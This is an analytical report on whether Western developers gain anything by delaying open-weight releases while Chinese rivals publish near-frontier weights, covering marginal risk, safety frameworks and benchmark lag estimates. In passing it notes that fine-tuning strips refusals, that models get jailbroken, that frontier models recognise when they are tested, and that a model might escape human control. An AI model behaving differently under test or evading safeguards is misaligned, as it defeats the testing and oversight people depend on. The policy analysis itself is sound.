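# Delaying open release of AI models when rivals publish near-frontier weights at once

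## What a release lag is and why rivals' releases matter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Some Western developers publish a model's weights only after the frontier, the highest capability among publicly available models at a given date, has moved past it. Others never publish the weights of their best models. Developers usually wait for safety reasons, because they can correct or withdraw a closed model but not copies that others have downloaded. Since January 2025, though, Chinese developers have repeatedly published the weights of strong new models within days of launching them. It is therefore unclear how much one company, or one country's companies, can still achieve by waiting.

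### What publishing the weights allows

A large language model is essentially an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold much of what the model has learned. American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, so people can use GPT or Claude but not download them. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights publicly, typically on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files.

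Open-weight models are usually not open-source, because the training data and the code that produced them stay private. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). The missing data and code are a serious problem for scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does. They matter less for controlling how a model is used, because the weights are what an outsider needs to repurpose it, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

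The most immediate use is private hosting. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, which keeps sensitive data in-house and guarantees that the same version will still be available next year. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) mention languages with little training data and specialised professional work as uses that a closed developer might neglect. They add that some research on safety and on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not give. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes near-frontier weights, produced the framework jointly.

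Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running a large one is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that hosting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even at reduced numerical precision. The processors alone cost about $200,000. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has roughly seven times as many parameters. Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, because smaller copies tend to follow. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, it also published six small models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Solaiman and colleagues note that the smaller of these can run on a personal computer.

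### What publishing ends for good

Some safeguards against misuse, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers, so a private copy of the model lacks them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, and further training can remove it. One person who removes it can then share the altered model with everyone else. Tse and colleagues also describe how ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakens refusals.

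After an open release, the developer no longer sees what people do with the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to an account. If it finds a flaw, it can offer a corrected version, but only users who choose to install it get the fix, whereas the host of a closed model can change it for all users at once. Licence terms do not restore this control. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

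In 2026, a US Commerce Department order forced the American developer Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. A similar order to a company that had already published its weights might have shut down that company's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. That permanence worries safety teams, but it also protects users from losing access. Landay argues that, for people who relied on the two Anthropic models, the order was a preview of how quickly access to closed AI can become a bargaining chip.

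A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release is permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for postponing the company's first open-weight model in years. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

### Release lag, catch-up time and score gap

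The release lag is the time a developer deliberately waits between first deploying a capability and publishing weights with that capability. Catch-up time is the time between the first closed model at a given capability level and the first open-weight model at that level, whoever publishes it. The score gap is the difference in benchmark score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

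Suppose an American developer launches a closed model on 1 January and plans to publish its weights on 1 October. On 1 March the model leads a benchmark with 70 points, and the best open-weight model has 60. On 1 May a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the American one. The release lag is nine months, the catch-up time is four months, and the score gap on 1 March was ten points. Anyone can download an equally capable model from 1 May, five months before the American developer plans to publish its weights.

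A company can set its own release lag, but catch-up time depends on the skill, computing power and willingness to publish of all its rivals. Catch-up time can also differ by capability. An open-weight model may match the frontier in writing web pages long before it does so in finding software flaws. A score gap does not convert neatly into months either. On 23 October 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had given the Chinese model 55 points and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 58 points. The Kimi weights were due within two weeks. The three-point gap could represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how fast scores are rising.

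### The case for waiting

In its simplest form, the argument for a release lag is that a developer should first offer the model in a way that keeps the developer in control, watch how people use it, and publish the weights once the developer understands the model and defences against its misuse exist. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines for developers, recommends starting with closed or restricted access and releasing the weights only when no substantial harm has emerged over "a sufficient time period".

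The waiting period is meant to give the developer time to learn and everyone else time to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, discusses such preparations but cautions that there is little concrete evidence on how well they work against harms from AI.

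In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, which gave people time to learn about it before the full model came out eight months later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that testing had by then exposed some of the model's capabilities and limitations, but by no means all.

Closed deployment is also a flawed test of whether a model is safe to release openly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that outsiders who hold the weights can remove the safeguards and train in abilities that the original model did not show. A year without incident on the developer's servers is therefore evidence about the model with its filters and refusals intact, not the model a malicious user would run. OpenAI tried to address this problem before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b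 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that staff fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and concluded that even then it stayed below the level of danger the company calls "High". Such a test takes time but does not require months of public use, so a developer could accept the need for it and still see little point in a long release lag.

### The challenge from rivals' releases

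A developer who waits doesn't control when the capability becomes public, although all of this assumes it does. Özcan and colleagues explain that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests. It gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted a post by Aidan Clark, who led the research: "This one can't be deprecated." Within a day of the announcement, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released an open-weight model called Kimi K2.

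When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it compared the model with open-weight models already in circulation. On most of its biological tests, at least one of those models, without any special training, performed nearly as well as the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI's staff had fine-tuned for harm. OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead, since the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The comparison also suggests that a longer wait would have kept little new capability out of circulation. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) highlights a companion study in which OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

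Open-weight language models had been popular since Meta released Llama in 2023, but a run of Chinese releases made them serious challengers at the frontier. DeepSeek (2025) released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day as the hosted version, under a licence that lets anyone sell the model or distil from it. The company said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest closed models. Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 on 11 July (CGTN, *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release*, 2025) and released a successor, K2.6, in April 2026.

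The pace then picked up. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the company had promised to release the weights on 27 July, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that it did. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights had been released.

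These companies have release lags too. The lag was zero for R1, three days for GLM-5.2, eleven days for Kimi K3 and at most thirteen days for K3.1 Pro. Near-frontier weights stay off the internet mostly because Chinese developers need time to build an equivalent model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. The challenge also comes from more than one company. In the same month as Kimi K3, the Chinese firm Alibaba promised the weights of its Qwen3.8, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, entered the field with an open-weight model named Inkling.

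When rivals publish near-frontier weights at once, a Western developer that holds its own back cannot count on controlling when the public gets the capability, only whether the public gets it from that developer. What does the delay still protect, and what does the developer or its country give up by waiting?

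## The logic of holding back when others publish

A model with only two dates shows why a Western release lag can still offer some protection once Chinese developers publish near-frontier weights, and why a longer lag is not necessarily safer.

### A model with two dates

Suppose a developer launches a closed model with a capability that no open-weight model has, and plans to publish the weights L months later, its release lag. Suppose also that a rival publishes weights with the same capability R months after the launch. Anyone can download a model with that capability after L or R months, whichever is shorter, written min(L, R).

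Compared with publishing on day 0, a lag of L months protects for min(L, R) months, where R is the number of months from day 0 until a rival publishes a comparable model. With L = 3 and R = 5, the lag protects for three months, and waiting two months longer would have protected for two more. With L = 9 and R = 4, it protects for four months, and for the other five the developer withholds something that people can already get from a rival. A developer that never publishes also gets R months of protection.

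Delaying the open release of a model after its closed launch gives some protection unless a rival publishes an equal model on the day of that launch. Chinese developers need time to build an equal model, so a delay gives some protection as long as they are behind. Each month of delay adds a month of protection until a rival publishes an equal model, after which further delay adds none.

The catch-up time is min(L, R), where L is how long the leading developers keep their weights closed and R is how long their rivals need to publish comparable ones. When L is longer than R, measured catch-up times estimate R.

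The same arithmetic applies to a country. If a government made all its developers wait, L would be the compulsory lag and R the time until someone abroad published an equally capable model. For a single American company, R also depends on other American companies that publish weights, such as Thinking Machines. The company's R can therefore be shorter than the country's, so a lag could protect for longer if all American developers observed it than if only one did.

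While a developer withholds a model's weights, customers can still use the model on the developer's servers, behind filters and monitoring. The delay prevents only the misuse that those safeguards would stop, so it prevents less when they are easier to get around. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, because people can get around API safeguards too.

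### When nobody knows the rival's date

A developer has to choose its lag before it knows R. Suppose R is equally likely to be two, four or eight months. A six-month lag protects for two, four or six months, an average of four. A twelve-month lag protects for two, four or eight months, an average of about 4.7, so doubling the lag adds only two-thirds of a month of protection on average.

If there is also a 20% chance that rivals stop publishing altogether, the lag protects for its full length in that case. The average protection from the six-month lag then rises slightly, to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 months. For the twelve-month lag it rises to 0.8 × 4.67 + 0.2 × 12, or about 6.1 months. The second half-year of waiting now adds 1.7 months of protection, and 1.2 of those come from the possibility that rivals stop. The case for a long lag therefore depends heavily on how likely rivals are to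 stop.

Each extra month of waiting protects only if no rival has published yet, so its expected value, in months of protection, is the probability that none has.

| Month of waiting | Chance that it still protects, if R is 2, 4 or 8 | Same, with a 20% chance that rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3–4 | 67% | 73% |
| 5–8 | 33% | 47% |
| 9–12 | 0% | 20% |
| **Average protection, L = 6** | **4.0 months** | **4.4 months** |
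| **Average protection, L = 12** | **4.7 months** | **6.1 months** |

Waiting also has a downside, which a developer can weigh against the protection it offers. If the developer thinks the benefit of a month of protection is three times the downside of a month of withholding, it should keep waiting as long as the chance of getting that protection is above one in three. With the figures in the last column, that means waiting eight months.

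A developer can see when a rival publishes, so it does not have to fix its lag in advance. It could wait up to twelve months but publish as soon as an equal open-weight model appears. In the example without the 20% chance, this rule gives the same 4.7 months of protection as a fixed twelve-month lag, but the developer waits 4.7 months on average instead of twelve. The rule is clearly better on paper, but in practice the developer has to judge whether the rival's model really is equal, and it may have commercial reasons to decide that it is.

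### Loosening the assumptions

**Different capabilities have different values of R.** Publishing a model's weights releases all its capabilities at once, but rivals match those capabilities at different times. If they match its web programming after two months and its ability to find software flaws after ten, a six-month lag protects for two months in web programming and for six in finding flaws. Finding flaws matters far more for safety, so parity on a general benchmark does not show that the lag has stopped working. A general benchmark can also make the lag look more protective than it is. If the leader's model is well past the point where it could help with a particular attack, rivals only have to reach that point, which may take them less time than matching the model overall.

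**The leader's weights could speed rivals up.** Rivals could study published weights, train them further or use them for distillation, so R may depend on L. The published model's capability is already open, but rivals could match the next model sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals need six months to match a new closed model, or five if they have its predecessor's weights. Publishing this year's model early would then take a month of protection from next year's, a loss that min(L, R) for this year's model doesn't include. The real effect could be small, since rivals that already have near-frontier weights may have less to learn from someone else's.

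**Rivals can distil from the hosted model.** Distillation requires a model's outputs, which customers can get from the day of the closed launch. If it works well, the launch shortens R, and keeping the weights private does not prevent that. The developer would have to detect and ban the accounts involved, or launch the hosted model later. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the distillation claims are true, open models largely depend on spending by closed developers. He adds that some people doubt the accusations, on grounds of timing and technical effectiveness. At least one developer is taking countermeasures. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post of 30 September 2026 on disrupting "a coordinated model-distillation campaign". How many months rivals save by distilling is disputed.

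The cost of running very large models, or a lack of expertise, can keep people from using a rival's weights even after R, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Suppose a rival releases a model with trillions of parameters in month four, while the leader has an equally capable one that fits on a laptop. If the leader continues to hold back its weights, it still keeps the capability from people who cannot afford the hardware for the rival's model. Hosting companies narrow this difference by renting out access to large open-weight models. However, they know which models they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

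Even two models with the same abilities and running costs are not perfect substitutes. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI ask when a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the risk of misuse. Malicious users would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable, and think the third is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

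Publishing weights means giving up most safeguards, so these conditions also apply to a second open release. Awareness is probably the least important of them, since a release like Kimi K3 makes international news, but a model from a famous American company could still attract people who would not have looked for a Chinese one. Some harms also grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and damage to mental health, which a second widely used model would spread further even if nobody misused it. And if each of two models had a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both would roughly double the probability of an escape. Waiting beyond R therefore usually protects a little, though much less than waiting before R.

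### The unilateralist's curse

R is the time until the first rival publishes, so it depends on the least cautious developer able to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse a general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents, who all want only the common good, can each take an action that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment, the action happens more often than it should.

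When several developers could publish a harmful model, it takes only one misjudgment for the model to be released. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do more good than harm, the chance of a harmful release is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though no developer's judgment has become worse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is the one who valued the item most highly and so may well have paid too much.

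Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. A developer could apply it before publishing a capability that several others have but keep closed, since their restraint is evidence that publishing is more dangerous than it seems to the developer. Knowing about the problem may also help. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect agents as such, because those who recognise that they are fallible will act more cautiously.

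Publishing weights fits the theory because one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. This also explains why R may shrink as more developers reach the frontier, even if all of them are responsible.

The theory fits companies' motives less well. It describes altruists who disagree about what is good for everyone, whereas a company may publish weights to win customers or weaken a competitor. Altruists could solve much of their problem by sharing evidence and deferring to the group. A company that expects to profit from a release might see the same evidence and go ahead anyway, so changing its decision would take incentives or rules. The theory is also little help to a developer whose rivals have already published, since holding back can no longer prevent the harm that others feared.

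Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Supporters of open weights could reasonably make the same argument about software that established companies would have preferred to keep private. The comparison is weaker for a capability that could help cause mass casualties, because one bad release might outweigh many good ones.

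### Marginal risk

Many developers and policymakers now approach the question through marginal risk. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, an earlier policy brief had urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with six steps:

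1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the procedure to examine sexual images that people make of others without their consent. Long before open image models, people made these images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot generated more than 100,000 of them. Open models made the problem worse because someone could fine-tune a model on a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. Many of the models ran on an ordinary phone, so stopping their spread was not feasible, although platforms could still remove the images and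 the fine-tuned models. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. There was no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with them, attackers already had other tools, and defenders could use AI too. But the paper assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The 2024 conclusion is therefore weak evidence about the risk from an open-weight model with that ability.

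Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in all but one. The dangers could still be real, but the studies on their own were not enough to show that open models had increased them.

A rival's release changes the second step because, from R onward, the existing risk includes an open model with the capability. The marginal risk of the leader's own release therefore drops, even though the leader's model has not changed. The model with two dates leads to the same conclusion, but the six steps require evidence about a specific threat, so it is harder to pass off a high score on a general benchmark as proof that a release is harmless.

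The procedure does not establish how long a developer should wait. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not compare the risks of a release with its benefits or account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of, which matters because a developer cannot reverse an open release.

A comparison made on release day can become outdated. Later fine-tuning can change the result, and Tse and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning can make misuse more practical if the model remains easy to jailbreak (trick into answering requests it would normally refuse). Pre-release tests have also become less reliable because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues recommend defining in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

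### The ratchet objection

Critics worry that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every developer accepts releases that raise the total risk by no more than 2%, twenty such releases could raise it by almost half without any developer breaking its rule. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one developer abandons a precaution and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, also warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

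Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. Using a good existing system as the benchmark raises standards over time, whereas comparing a model with a rival's weakest safeguards lowers them.

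One reply is that the objection is right about total risk, but it does not follow that one developer could have reduced that risk by holding back. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, total risk is almost the same whether or not another company publishes its own. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of the effect of that company's decision. Total risk is a better guide for a government deciding how much to spend on defences or whether to regulate all developers at once.

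A release that adds no dangerous capability to what is already open does not raise the baseline much, apart from the effects of extra users and combinations of models. The baseline ratchets up when developers treat a slightly better model as equal to existing ones. OpenAI's differing assessments of gpt-oss in biology show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A developer could avoid most of the problem by testing each release against existing open models and not publishing any that exceeds them in a dangerous domain.

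A developer could also keep a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between marginal-risk assessments and standards fixed at a particular point in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a fixed standard for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company asks whether a model could replace experts whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if only the AI models of 2023 existed. Later releases by rivals do not make that test easier to pass, but every strong model may eventually fail it, including those whose release would change nothing. Using both baselines seems better than using one, because the fixed baseline measures how dangerous the situation has become and the marginal one measures how much a particular release contributes.

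A rival's earlier release may not protect a developer in court. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

### What companies' safety frameworks allow

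Most leading Western developers have published safety frameworks, voluntary policies that specify which dangerous capabilities they test for and what precautions they will take. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen such frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these passages let a company relax its precautions after a rival's release. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote don't set a date for publishing weights, but they resemble the rule of waiting until an equal model appears.

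OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most detailed clause on this. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of serious danger, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

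That last condition would be hard to meet with an open-weight release, because users could train away any stronger refusals and OpenAI's server-side protections would not apply. The clause therefore makes more sense as permission to loosen restrictions on a hosted model than to publish the weights of a dangerous one.

The framework also takes rivals into account less conspicuously. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that step. However, releasing a hosted model's weights can require a new assessment if the earlier one no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI should also test what malicious users could achieve by fine-tuning.

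In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and in September it applied the framework to Astra. However, the clause may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Its previous policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The current version, in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.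 The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe.

Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend explicitly on its rivals. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors with such models all have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary. It makes no similar promise for when a competitor has caught up and is careless, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in other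 situations too.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but considered it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the change, noted that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

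The remaining clauses are less specific. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google said it might adjust the recommended security for a model's weights if the model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the successor to version 3.0. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including existing open-weight models. Amazon's framework includes a similar comparison with public research and tools.

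Meta's February 2025 framework went furthest, counting a model as reaching its "critical" risk threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this rule meant that no Meta model could reach the threshold once a rival had published an equally useful one, however dangerous both were.

All these clauses require a company to judge someone else's model. Williams and colleagues think companies will often get this wrong, because competitors keep some safeguards confidential and may exaggerate their models' performance. Open-weight rivals are easier to assess than closed ones. A company can download the model, remove its refusals and run the same dangerous-capability tests it uses on its own. It also knows that private copies have no server-side filters. It could do this before relaxing anything, and publish the results so that others can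 check whether the two models are equal.

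## How far open-weight models trail on general benchmarks

Because leading closed developers rarely publish their best weights, the time open-weight models take to catch up is a fair guide to how long delaying a release can offer protection. For general capability, estimates made in 2026 range from under two months to about ten months. They vary partly because of real differences between models and partly because they use different tests, measurement dates and definitions of catching up.

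### One scale for many tests

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, because all the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The equation lets researchers compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two did take.

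Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of these researchers work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models that have results from at least four benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly meant that a model could complete tasks twice as long.

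### Epoch AI's four months

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 29 May 2026) uses the index to measure the gap. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last day when the leading frontier model was not significantly better. It counted the time between those two days as the gap, then averaged the gaps over the whole period.

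Every ECI score is an estimate, so the researchers used bootstrap samples to judge whether one model was "significantly better" than another. For each sample, they drew benchmark results at random from their full set, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, they counted it as having caught up, even if it lost in all the others.

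The estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on whether the uncertainty in its score is taken into account. K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 on 18 November 2025). By these central estimates, the frontier passed K2.6's level in November, five months before K2.6 came out. But K2.6's score was uncertain by several points. If it beat both Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 in 5% of samples, but none of the stronger models that followed in February, the gap would drop to about two and a half months.

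The gap averaged four months over the whole period. It would have been six months if the researchers had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the uncertainty in the scores allows for it, so the gap looks shorter when models have few results and their scores are less certain. The six-month figure is more useful to a developer that wants to wait until an equal model is available.

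The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, or about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, this gap would mean the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months in October 2025, but the rise to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. It covered the period since January 2023 and averaged over levels of the index instead of over days. The score gap at that time was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

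A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This is longer than the three-month lag for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. The two figures can differ because Llama counts as an open-weight model but not as a Chinese one, and because the Chinese-American comparison averaged over days and treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

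Older estimates of the gap are much higher. Epoch AI earlier estimated 5 to 22 months, and TIME reported in November 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the original GPT-4. Those estimates predate DeepSeek's R1 and are of little use for judging how long delaying a release would offer protection today. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so even a constant gap in months would mean a growing gap in capability.

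### Why the gap grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Like Epoch's index, it uses item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first closed model to reach the same score until the open model's weights were published. This method is close to Epoch's stricter rule because it makes no allowance for uncertainty.

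Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, when it launched at the start of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi was still the best open-weight model.

Measured this way, the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it before K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, the gap grew to 195 days and then fell to 64. The average over those 100 days would be 145 days, or nearly five months. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest gap in the cycle, and two studies may differ by a month only because they measured at different points in it.

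When a new closed model appears, the score gap widens at once, but the time gap keeps growing by one day each day, unless the best open-weight model had been level with the frontier until then. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points and Kimi had 337.

The lag also depends on which launch date is used. K3 and K3.1 Pro were only 84 and 52 days behind when Moonshot first offered them to customers. That lag is the better measure of Moonshot's skill, but anyone who needs the weights has to wait until they are published.

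Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and it immediately became the strongest American open-weight model. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score of 323 in June, 175 days earlier. Raschka puts the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, delaying release would still protect an American company for only about half a year by this measure, because its American rivals publish theirs.

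### One closed model, several catch-up times

OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Researchers have since measured how long open-weight models took to match it, and the longest estimate is more than twice the shortest.

Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind on the Progress Index when it was released in January 2025. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so by that measure open-weight models caught up in a little over four months.

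Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured a lag of 8.5 months in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They work at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, and ran most of the tests themselves. They ran each open-weight model on software and hardware from its time. They scored models on each benchmark relative to the best result of the period, which they set to 100, then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's model, and only an updated R1, released in May 2025, closed the gap.

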